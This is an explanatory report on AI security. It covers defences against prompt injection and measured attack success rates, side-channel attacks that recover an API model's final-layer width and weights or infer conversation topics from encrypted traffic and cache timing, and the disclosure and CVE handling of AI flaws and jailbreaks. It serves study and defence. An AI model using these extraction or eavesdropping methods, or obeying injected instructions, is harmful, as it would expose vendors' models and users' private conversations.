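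The zero for Fable 5.1 is encouraging but hard to interpret. The requests that looked like hacking went to the older model, so the two models handled different kinds of requests. Gray Swan trained its earlier attacking program on older Claude models and ran it unchanged on newer ones. If it trained the stronger version in the same way, the result shows that attacks on older models transfer poorly to Fable 5.1, and an attacker trained on Fable 5.1 might do better.

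The browsing result of zero has a similar limit, because people wrote those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 and did not design them to beat auto mode. The twelve language-model defences described earlier also looked strong until someone attacked them adaptively. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7% of scenarios, at 95% confidence.

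A stronger attacker can also change which settings appear riskiest. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. When the model controlled a computer screen without safeguards, the chance of a breach within 200 attempts was 78.6%. By September, screen control was the safest setting in the table and coding the least safe. Better training probably explains the improvement in screen control. The stronger attack program accounts for much of the worse coding result, since it succeeded about six times as often as the earlier one against the same model.

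The most capable model is not always the most robust. Without filters, 19.47% of the stronger coding attacks and 0.28% of the browsing attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, both far lower than the rates for Fable 5.1. But the probe reduced Sonnet 5's rate for coding attacks only to 15.76%, so most of the coding attacks that worked on Sonnet 5 also got past the probe.

### Limiting what an injection can cause

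A third approach assumes that some injections will succeed and restricts what they can do. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. A company would not let a stranger search its files, so a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to search them either. Ordinary software can enforce this by removing the search tool, which works even if an injection succeeds.

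The rule is safe but would make many assistants useless, because users want them to combine outside messages with private files. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and other researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is less restrictive. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the minutes of a meeting to the client named in some notes. CaMeL divides the work:

- One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: open the notes, find the client's address, send the minutes there.
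- A second model reads the notes and returns the address. It has no tools.
- Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a record of where each value came from. Before each action it checks a security rule, such as one that allows the minutes to go only to people who attended.

An injection in the notes can make the second model return the wrong address, but it cannot add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the notes. The security rule can still stop the minutes from going to a stranger. CaMeL thus restores much of the separation between instructions and data that a parameterised query provides, although the system around the models enforces it and the models themselves still have no such boundary.

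This protection makes agents somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, while an undefended system completed 84%. CaMeL is least suited to open-ended requests, such as "do what this email asks", because the right steps depend on the untrusted text. It also cannot stop an injection from making a summary false. Someone has to write the security rules, and if the software asks users to approve too many actions, they may start approving them without reading.

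The three approaches can work together. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists several defences that Microsoft uses. They include spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it more easily; a filter called Prompt Shields; and FIDES, which tracks where information came from and limits where it can go.

### Contain the flaw or accept a low rate

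David C argues that language models have no inherent boundary between instructions and data, and that filters and training only try to impose one. He therefore advises developers to treat prompt injection as a permanent risk and ask what would happen if an attacker directly controlled the model's tools. If the result would be unacceptable, the task may not suit a language model. The Decoder reports that OpenAI likewise admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

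Others point out that attack success rates have fallen quickly. The Decoder suggested in a headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" the problem for browsers, because no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with auto mode on. No security measure is perfect, and companies already let employees read email even though some will fall for fraudulent messages. By this reasoning, a model that obeys one injection in a thousand could be safer than the person it replaces.

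The comparison with employees is imperfect because copies of a model are more alike than people are. Every copy has the same weights, so an injection that works on one will probably work on many, whereas a fraudulent message that fools one employee may fail with the next. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, as Anthropic notes in its card. An average of one success in a thousand attempts could therefore mean that almost every injection fails everywhere, while a rare one works nearly everywhere until the developer notices it. Logging helps because attackers usually have to refine an injection, and their failed attempts may leave traces. But an attacker who practises on a private copy of the product leaves no traces of those attempts in the victim's logs.

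The acceptable rate of successful attacks therefore depends on what the agent can do. A 1% chance of a poor restaurant recommendation is tolerable. Anthropic measured the same rate for its browser extension, which can act on a user's behalf, and PYMNTS judged it a meaningful risk. For an agent that can move money or read confidential files, the evidence favours containment, because the measured rates depend heavily on the attacker, while a rule enforced by ordinary software does not. For an agent with little access, training and filters may already be enough.

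### Four dates

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| First described | May 2022, in Preamble's private report to OpenAI; September 2022 in public. Greshake and colleagues described planted instructions in February 2023 |
| First shown on a deployed system | September 2022, on an automated Twitter account; February 2023 for planted instructions, on Bing Chat |
| First fix or mitigation shipped | No fix. An early mitigation arrived in July 2024 with GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to rank instructions by source |
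| Status in late 2026 | Unfixed but much harder to exploit. In September 2026, 15 attempts from a fixed set of attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. A stronger attacker in coding tasks succeeded in 12.80% of attempts against Fable 5.1 with a filter on |

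## What model outputs and response timing reveal

Companies that sell access to a language model usually keep its weights secret and encrypt its conversations with users, but some information still leaks. The scores that a model gives to possible next tokens can reveal the width of its layers and some of its weights. The sizes of encrypted messages can reveal what an answer is about, and the delay before an answer starts can reveal that someone else recently sent a similar prompt. These leaks result from sensible design choices that save computation or show users an answer sooner, so they can't be fixed by correcting a faulty line of code.

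### A short vector behind 100,000 scores

A language model turns a prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden vector, and its final layer turns that list into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has l tokens and the hidden vector g has h numbers, the logits are

z = W × g,

where W is a table of weights with l rows and h columns. With 100,000 tokens and a hidden width of 4,096, W has about 410 million weights. If the hidden vector were as long as the vocabulary, W alone would have 10 billion, so designers have good reason to keep it short.

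A short hidden vector limits which logits the model can produce. Suppose a model has three tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, a and b, and W gives the logits a, b and a + b. Anyone who saw enough of the model's logits would notice that the third is always the sum of the other two, and could conclude that two numbers determine all three.

The same reasoning works at full size. Suppose an attacker collects the logits for 5,000 different prompts and places them side by side in a table Q, with 100,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Each column is W times some hidden vector, so

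Q = W × H,

where H has 4,096 rows. The rank of Q, the number of independent directions in which its columns vary, is therefore at most 4,096, however many prompts the attacker adds. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, gives the amount of variation in each direction. In exact arithmetic at least 904 of the 5,000 singular values would be zero. Rounding makes them tiny instead, so the attacker looks for a sudden drop in the values, and its position gives the width.

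The calculation also recovers W, but only in the scrambled form W × G, where G is an unknown table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. Replacing W with W × G and every hidden vector g with G⁻¹ × g would leave the logits unchanged, so an attacker cannot tell from the logits alone which version the model uses. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, proved that some such ambiguity remains in all the common designs. G has about 4% as many numbers as W, so an attacker still learns most of the information in the layer.

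The method can't go further because earlier layers contain non-linear steps, which break the argument. The attacker therefore doesn't get the rest of the weights or a working copy of the model. The width does give a hint of the model's total size, because wider models usually have more weights.

### The attack on OpenAI's models

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all its logits. OpenAI's programming interface (API) returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let users add a "logit bias" B to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely, and a large bias lifts any token into the top five. A log-probability is a logit minus an amount that is the same for every token in the reply. Subtracting one log-probability y from another removes that amount:

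zᵢ − zᵣ = (yᵢ − B) − yᵣ,

where i is a token with the bias and r is a reference token without it. These differences are all the attack needs. Each query gives four of them, so a full vector of 100,000 logits takes about 25,000 queries. Finding only the width is cheaper, because logits for slightly more than 4,096 tokens are enough.

Carlini and colleagues first checked the method on six open models, and for five of them the result was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, because the model barely uses about a dozen of its dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then attacked five of its commercial models:

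| Model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. Using the best possible G, the recovered weights for ada and babbage differed from the real ones by about 0.0005 and 0.0007. In the tests on open models, random weights were off by about 0.02.

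Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness and published it the same month, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (March 2024). They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from a version of gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They estimated the width at about 4,096 because designers traditionally choose powers of two and faulty replies would have raised the count. The figure is therefore partly a guess, and OpenAI did not always choose powers of two, as babbage-002's width of 1,536 shows.

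### What the vendors restricted

Carlini and his co-authors had the idea for the attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that commercial APIs exposed enough information for it to work. According to their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they built a working attack in November 2023 and notified the vendors in December. Google changed its API after a 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024.

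Both companies limited queries that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities, but the attack is still possible. An attacker who cannot see log-probabilities can adjust the bias on a token until it becomes the model's first choice, and the size of that bias gives the logit. The best attack of this kind needed 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25, about fifteen times as many.

Removing the logit bias would stop every known version of the attack, and Anthropic's models were not vulnerable because it had never offered one. But programmers use the bias to ban unwanted words, keep an answer to a required format or imitate the effect of fine-tuning. The restriction that Google and OpenAI chose still let people use either feature on its own. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of its uses.

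Customers also lost a way to check on the vendor. Each model's logits lie in their own subspace, which can be used to identify the model. Finlayson and colleagues tested successive training snapshots of Pythia, a small open model, and found that an output fitted only the subspace of the snapshot that produced it. A customer could use this to detect an unannounced change of model, or a company selling someone else's open model as its own. Finlayson and colleagues therefore consider the leak a useful feature and see no need for vendors to close it. That seems reasonable if only the width leaks, since Carlini and colleagues found no immediate practical harm even in losing the layer. The main reason to restrict the API is that other attacks might build on this one.

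Vendors could also change the model by adding a non-linear step wider than the vocabulary. This would remove the limit on the logits but require an enormous layer. They could instead add random noise in fake dimensions, which takes fewer resources and made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide instead of 768.

### Token lengths in encrypted messages

Chat services usually stream an answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text but not its length, because with the usual methods

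size of encrypted message = size of text + a constant.

*Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, a post by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gives an example from an answer about Portugal. The message carrying the token "Port" had a length of 95, and the next, carrying "ug", a length of 93. If a service resends the whole answer so far with each new token, as some do, an eavesdropper subtracts each message's size from that of the next.

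An internet provider, or somebody on the same Wi-Fi network, can therefore obtain a list of token lengths. The list alone is ambiguous. For example, there are nearly 800,000 ways to complete "She has a … and a …" with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to turn lengths into sentences, using more than half a million answers from GPT-4, which tends to repeat stock phrases. They gave the model each reconstructed sentence as context for the next.

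On 10,000 test answers, the attack found the topic of the opening segment, roughly the first sentence, 54.5% of the time, and 28.9% of its reconstructions were very close in meaning to the original. For whole answers, the figures fell to 38% and 5.5%. The test for a correct topic was lenient. One answer began by saying that certain foods help with mental focus and productivity, which the attack reconstructed as "weight loss and inflammation." This counted as a success, although an eavesdropper would have learned only that the user had asked about food, not why.

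In real traffic, the attack's success rate on opening segments ranged from 17.7% for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs, to 53% for the company's marketplace of customised chatbots. It was 41% for Microsoft's Copilot, even though the attacking model had been trained only on GPT-4's answers.

Weiss and colleagues found the signal in 11 of the 16 services they examined, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude, and contacted the vendors. Cloudflare responded in March 2024 by adding a field of random length to every message. This used a little extra data, and customers didn't have to change anything. The attack's accuracy varied widely between prompts and models in Cloudflare's own tests, and the company had seen no malicious use. It also pointed out that an eavesdropper can't check whether a reconstruction is right.

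### Recognising a topic without reading the words

In *Whisper Leak*, the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried the easier task of telling whether a conversation was about a chosen topic, using the sizes of the messages and the time between them. They chose the legality of money laundering, had a language model write 100 versions of a question about it, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They combined the resulting encrypted traffic with traffic from up to 11,716 unrelated Quora questions. They then trained classifiers on this traffic and tested them on versions of the money laundering question left out of the training data.

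They measured success by average precision, which is the share of flagged conversations that really are on the topic, averaged over stricter and looser settings of the classifier. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71.2%, for one of Amazon's models.

Far fewer than half the conversations in a real network will be about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected their results to a network with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every relevant one. For 17 models, they report that an eavesdropper could catch 20% of the relevant conversations with no false alarms. The experiment was too small to establish this. Even with no false alarms in all 11,716 unrelated conversations, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1 in 3,900, at 95% confidence. At that rate,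 the network would produce about 2.6 false alarms for every relevant conversation, and more than 90% of the flagged conversations would be unrelated. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about the projection. However, their attack improved with more data, and longer conversations, which they did not test, might leak more.

They tested three remedies on versions of GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

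| Remedy | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data in each message |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Adding fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Padding disguises the sizes but not the timing, which is one reason it helps only partly. In a simulation, sending tokens in groups worked much better for most other models. But some services that already did this, presumably for efficiency, were still exposed. For example, the attack scored 99% on Alibaba's Qwen models, which sent about 4.4 tokens at a time. The researchers judged that padding probably leaves no practical risk from current attacks, though better attacks could change that.

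McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or never replied. OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a page of its developer documentation, describes the padding as on by default. Developers who trust their network can turn it off to save bandwidth.

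### Replies that start too soon

A model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce the first token. Many providers keep the intermediate results for recent prompts in a cache. If a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the service reuses the stored results and computes only the rest. Reuse does not change the answer, because in these models the results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. But the reply starts sooner, and if all customers share one cache, a fast reply can mean that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

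In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account, then used another account to send a prompt whose first 95% was identical, and timed the reply to the second prompt. They compared 250 such timings with 250 for entirely new prompts. They reported caching only if chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests. A test cost at most about $8.

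They found caching at eight providers, and seven shared a cache among all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, the model with the shared cache was one that turns text into numbers for searching. Its chat model, like Anthropic's, shared a cache only within a customer's organisation, as the company's documentation said. The average precision in telling cached prompts from new ones was mostly around 80%. A negative result does not prove that a provider has no cache, since DeepSeek's documented cache made no measurable difference to its response times.

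The attack can confirm a guess about what someone wrote, but it is a poor way to discover unknown text. Reconstructing a prompt one token at a time would require detecting each additional cached token, which Gu and colleagues could not do reliably. Checking a guess also puts it in the cache, so a second measurement may detect only the attacker's own first attempt. Caching a short prompt saves too little time to detect easily, and accuracy fell to chance for very short prompts. The risk is greater for a long standard form with one private detail to fill in, because the attacker has few possibilities to try.

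The team notified the affected providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations, and OpenAI closed the leak in its search model. Giving each user a separate cache would fix the problem completely. Gu and colleagues expect this to keep much of the speed gained from caching, since different users rarely send prompts with the same long opening, but they did not measure the loss. A provider could instead keep a shared cache and delay the fast replies, which would still save computation, but customers would not get faster replies.

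### Who pays for the repair

Caching is safe when each user has a separate cache, so under the CVE Program's rules each shared cache could count as a separate vulnerability. Streaming is harder to classify. McDonald and Bar Or attribute the leak to practices common across the industry, not to a flaw in any one system, and none of their remedies removed it. Sending fixed-size messages at fixed intervals would give strong protection but would use much more bandwidth and add a lot of delay. Sending the whole answer at once would hide the individual tokens but still reveal the answer's total length. Other researchers have found that the total time a model takes can reveal the language of a translation.

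Google and OpenAI protected their own secrets by restricting their APIs, which took a feature away from their customers. Padding and separate caches protect customers' secrets instead, and the provider pays for the extra traffic and computation. Providers therefore have less self-interest in making these repairs, which may partly explain why some declined to act on Whisper Leak.

### Four dates

| Stage | Final layer | Message sizes | Cached prompts |
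|---|---|---|---|
| First described | March 2024, by Carlini and colleagues and by Finlayson and colleagues; the former had the idea in 2020 | March 2024, by Weiss and colleagues | 2024, by Song and others and by Zheng and others, mainly in simulations |
| First shown on a deployed system | March 2024, on five OpenAI models | March 2024, on ChatGPT and Copilot | September–October 2024, at seven providers that shared a cache among all customers |
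| First fix or mitigation shipped | Early 2024 at Google; 3 March 2024 at OpenAI | March 2024, at Cloudflare | Between October 2024 and February 2025, at five or more providers |
| Status in late 2026 | No confirmed change since March 2024, when the attack was more expensive but still possible | No confirmed change since November 2025, when several large providers had mitigations and others had declined | Fixable with separate caches. OpenAI had closed its leak by February 2025; the position at some other providers is unclear |

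## Reporting a flaw in an algorithm that nobody owns

When researchers found that OpenAI's programming interface leaked part of a model's final layer, they told OpenAI, which changed the interface. Ordinary disclosure depends on having an owner like OpenAI who can confirm the flaw and act on it. A training method has no owner, so people who find a flaw in one often don't know whom to tell.

### The ordinary route

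Coordinated disclosure usually begins with a private report to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the flaw affects several vendors. The vendor reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and writes a patch. Meanwhile, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo. The vendor then publishes the patch and an advisory, usually with a CVE identifier, and customers look for the affected version on their machines and update it.

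Much of that last step depends on the identifier. Security teams use scanners that recognise a program's version and look up the CVE entries for it. The US National Vulnerability Database accepts only flaws that have an identifier. Federal rules require civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and Spring and colleagues explain that people usually take "known" to mean listed in that database. If a flaw has no identifier, the people who would have to act on it may therefore never hear of it.

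### VU#425163

CERT/CC published a note on adversarial examples, VU#425163, on 19 March 2020. It covers all neural-network classifiers trained by gradient descent. In the cases CERT/CC knew of, the attack took between seconds and weeks on ordinary computers. Three of the note's four authors also worked on the paper by Spring and colleagues, which describes what would happen to this flaw at each stage of disclosure.

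CERT/CC had no vendor to tell about the flaw, so it notified none and listed none. For the hash function MD5, the Internet Engineering Task Force can act as the owner because it is the standards body that published the specification. No such body looks after the basic method of training neural networks by gradient descent, which dates from the late 1980s. The researchers who first described the method come closest to being its vendor, but Spring and colleagues concede that holding them responsible for maintenance would make little sense.

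No one could list the affected products, either. Companies seldom reveal which algorithm a product uses, and some may refuse to, claiming that the choice is a trade secret. A scanner can't detect the algorithm from outside the way it detects a web server's version number, so a security team would have to search its inventory largely by hand. Any such list would also include many products that no attacker can reach.

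CERT/CC knew of no practical fix but recommended adversarial training and the layered defences that any exposed software needs. A company that learned of the flaw could add safeguards, accept the risk or stop using the system, but it had no patch to install. An embargo would also have been pointless, because researchers had been publishing on the flaw for years.

### A severity of 10.0, or of 0

Security teams decide what to patch first partly by severity, which they usually take from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). To score a flaw, an analyst answers eight questions about a reasonable worst case. Four are about how easy the flaw is to exploit, and the rest are about how far the damage spreads and how it affects confidentiality, integrity and availability.

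Spring and colleagues answered them for VU#425163. An attacker may be able to work over a network, automate the attack, and succeed without a password or any action by the user. The damage can spread beyond the classifier, for instance to the car that relies on it. They rated the harm to integrity as high, and the harm to availability too, because the car might crash. They put the harm to confidentiality at none. In version 3.1 of CVSS, the score for a flaw whose damage spreads in this way is

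1.08 × (impact + exploitability), rounded up and capped at 10.

These answers give an impact of about 5.8 and an exploitability of about 3.9, so the formula yields 10.4, which is capped at the maximum of 10.0. This score depends heavily on the classifier being used in a car. If the classifier only recommends films, and an attacker can only distort the recommendations slightly, the same flaw scores 5.3. An algorithm has no single worst case because people can use it for almost anything.

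The published note shows a score of 0 only because the fields in its scoring form are blank or marked as not defined. Spring and colleagues suspect the fault lies with CVSS, which people have also criticised as a poor fit for medical devices, robots and industrial control systems.

### The argument over a CVE identifier

Spring and colleagues concluded that the flaw seemed to deserve a single identifier under the 2020 version of the CVE rule on methods that nobody can use securely, because nobody knew a secure way to train a classifier by gradient descent. CVE-2004-2761, which covers the weakness of MD5, was also a precedent.

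The CVE Program rules that took effect on 25 August 2026 keep that provision and in some ways strengthen the case. Organisations that assign identifiers may not refuse one solely because the technology is AI. They should assign one whether or not a fix exists, and lean towards assigning one if they can't decide.

Other parts of the same rules make a flaw in an algorithm harder to record. A record must name at least one product that is or might be affected, which is awkward for a technique, although Spring and colleagues read the 2020 rules as treating a shared algorithm as a product. The rules also advise against treating the bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. This arguably excludes a malware filter's failure to catch a disguised file. The rules make an exception for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective, but whether a classifier that keeps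 0.7% accuracy under attack qualifies is debatable.

When the authors discussed the question with CERT/CC's analysts, several people preferred an entry in CWE, the catalogue of kinds of weakness, because the flaw had no owner and attackers cannot reach many of the models. They also worried that a CVE identifier would create a deadline no one could meet, since many organisations require staff to fix every flaw that has one within a set time.

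NVIDIA proposes a useful test for whether a flaw in a model should receive an identifier, though it has a commercial interest in the answer. The test is whether the identifier would help users find and repair a problem in that particular model or would only restate an attack that works on all models. An identifier for gradient descent would clearly only restate such an attack. According to CVE Board minutes, a working group has drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should receive identifiers. Like NVIDIA, the group thinks most of the problems arise in applications rather than in models.

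Spring and colleagues also considered giving identifiers to individual trained models. This would have allowed more specific advice, such as using infrared cameras against the T-shirt. But every model known at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so every newly released model would have had an unresolved vulnerability entry. Researchers might have stopped sharing models to avoid the stigma.

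They made no final recommendation. A CWE entry seems the better option for gradient descent, because a CVE identifier mainly serves to start repair work and nobody knows how to repair the algorithm. However, security teams that organise their work around CVE entries may never see the CWE entry.

### CWE-1039

A suitable category, *CWE-1039*, already existed. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, added it to the catalogue in March 2018. It describes products that use machine learning or something similar to recognise complex inputs but do not properly handle inputs that someone has altered to mislead them. MITRE renamed and revised the entry in April 2025, and it now covers chatbots as well as image and speech recognition.

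The entry is a rough guide. It treats jailbreaks and prompt injection, which are separate attacks, as the same thing. It lists cleaning or transforming the input before the model sees it as a possible mitigation, but omits CERT/CC's warning that this fails against an attacker who expects it.

Flaws in individual products can still receive CVE identifiers under this category. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644* describes one in Windows Hello, Microsoft's biometric login, that let an attacker at the computer impersonate someone else. Such cases are rare, and cve.yack.one's mid-2026 listing, *CWE-1039*, has only three records. The listing may miss flaws that vendors filed under another category, but three is very few for a weakness found in nearly every image classifier that researchers have attacked.

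### Publish at once, or give notice

Security teams expect anyone who finds a flaw to warn the vendor and wait before publishing. Machine-learning researchers tend to publish first instead, a practice Spring and colleagues call a "zero notification" paradigm. By 2020 one widely followed list had more than 1,900 papers on adversarial examples, so requiring each to wait for a vendor would have affected a whole field.

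The researchers have a reasonable case. A paper on a general method often has no vendor to wait for, and an academic who delays can lose credit for a discovery. Open publication is also how the field finds out which defences work. Later attacks defeated dozens of defences that would still have looked sound if other people had been unable to study them.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in an early report that disclosure should inform users as well as vendors, because patches for machine-learning flaws tend to be partial and expensive, leaving users to do much of the work of protecting themselves. CSET also wanted disclosures to include working demonstrations, partly because attacks at the time were brittle and more useful as warnings than as weapons. This reason is weaker now that some attacks on chatbots work on several companies' products with almost the same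 wording.

The case for private notice is strongest when somebody can act on it. After researchers privately told them of flaws, Cloudflare hid the lengths of its tokens and several providers separated their customers' caches. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, point to jailbreaks that extract help with weapons. If someone posts one on social media, others may use it before the developer can block it. Companies can usually block a particular jailbreak once they know of it, even though they can't remove the underlying weakness.

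In spring 2026, maintainers of open-source software began to question embargoes for a different reason. Jeremy Stanley wrote on a public security mailing list that he was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found with a language model. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's version of Linux, replied that his team was already seeing independent groups using language models report the same flaw while the first report was still under embargo.

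In May, Bachmeyer (2026) argued in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that secrecy slows work on a patch, so it is worthwhile only if it keeps attackers from learning about the flaw. If a public model can find the flaw, an attacker may already know about it, so Bachmeyer concluded that maintainers should treat it as public and fix it in the open as fast as they can. An AI company's representative objected that publishing reports helps attackers and puts volunteers under time pressure, while private reports let volunteers work at their own pace.

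Ken Williams of Broadcom also described duplicates at an online forum in July 2026, saying that some companies had found a flaw themselves and then received the same finding from outsiders months later (CVE Program, 2026). Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added that AI tools find flaws in abandoned projects, where it is unclear who should assign an identifier. Neither the forum's notes nor the mailing list gives the share of findings that are duplicates, so the evidence for shortening embargoes is stronger than the evidence for ending them.

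The argument for openness also concerns ordinary bugs, which are patched sooner when people work on them in the open. Openness doesn't produce a patch for a flaw like the one in VU#425163, but it can still spread mitigations, and secrecy protects little once AI agents can devise attacks from published papers. A specific jailbreak is a harder case for openness, because the developer can block it quickly and a brief delay in disclosure may do some good.

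### What AI companies accept

Even a researcher who wants to report a flaw may find nowhere to send the report. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that build products with substantial AI, drawn from nine lists kept by the market-research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's reporting policy in the standard security file on its website, on platforms that run bug bounties (schemes that pay for reports), and through web searches.

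The team found 168 policies. Two researchers separately classified a sample of 100 passages about AI and largely agreed. The team also compared old versions of the policies to see when companies first mentioned AI.

Ninety-six of the 264 companies, or 36%, had no public way to report a flaw. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave little more than an email address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies that supply models did best, with about half mentioning AI and only 8% having no reporting channel. Among providers of data-science and machine-learning platforms, whose tools other developers build on, 68% had no channel.

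The policies that do mention AI differ in what they accept. These are the numbers of times that a policy included or excluded some of the main kinds of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
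| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of flaws that expose data or their own models. They are more reluctant to accept reports about how a model behaves, for reasons similar to CERT/CC's difficulty with gradient descent. Google says in its policy that a complete defence against jailbreaks may be infeasible, and OpenAI says in its own that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. Adversarial examples, the most studied weakness, came up only five times.

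Piao and colleagues class 115 companies as silent, but silence does not always mean refusal. One of them, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run commands. Another seven companies reject reports about AI outright. Companies that pay for reports of AI flaws mostly pay their ordinary rates. Of 33 bounties with public prices, 20 used the same scale for AI as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

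Policies have followed research slowly. Researchers published the first attack that copies a model through its answers in 2016, but no company explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The first of the policies to mention AI was Tripadvisor's, which excluded the company's AI product in December 2018. The gap was shorter for chatbots, though Piao and colleagues date a note by Asana on "prompt injection" to 2020, which looks doubtful because Simon Willison gave the flaw that name two years later. A late mention doesn't prove that a company ignored earlier reports, since it may have handled them under its general policy.

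Even when a reporting channel exists, the recipient may not act on a report. Piao and colleagues recount that Boucher and others told the makers of several commercial language-processing systems that a single invisible change to a text's encoding could disrupt those systems. Boucher's group received little response, and most of the model providers did not fix the problem at the time. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI's safety address evidence of a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply.

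As of August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with definite routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both require finders of weapons-related jailbreaks to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreements do not clearly allow finders to warn another company whose model has the same weakness, which is a serious defect when attacks transfer between models. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that aid hacking requires no such agreement and lets finders tell other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave work with people who look for jailbreaks, so they have an interest in better terms, but the restrictions they quote come from the companies' own rules.

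### One report for many vendors

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) shows how much the usual reporting process can do when a shared weakness is found in named products. Two people each found a way past chatbots' safety rules. One method worked on eight services and the other on seven, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, with almost the same wording on each.

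This time CERT/CC had companies to notify. It contacted most of them on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published its note on 25 April. Most had 50 days' notice, and X had 17. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services, but the note includes a statement from only one of the seven companies it lists, DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the report a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its architecture. A reader can't tell from the note which services changed, or whether the changes would stop a reworded version of the jailbreak.

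*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a process designed for AI, where a model seldom has a written policy for a flaw to violate. Developers would publish what each model is for and what it should do, and would extend that description when people commonly use the model in ways the developer had not foreseen. An automated check would test whether a reported flaw is reproducible, and an independent panel would settle disputes between finder and vendor. The panel could overcome a vendor's refusal to recognise a flaw, but the scheme still assumes that the flawed system has a vendor.

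Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), a related proposal by 34 authors, calls for a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a shared system for passing reports on. Some of the same people then built FLARE-AI, a website that turns one report into many, and released it on 1 July 2026.

*FLARE-AI*, the paper that describes the website, first compared 12 existing reporting systems. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Only CERT/CC and Google asked on their forms whether the flaw was already public, which is one of the first things a coordinator needs to know. The paper found little evidence that AI companies pass reports to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

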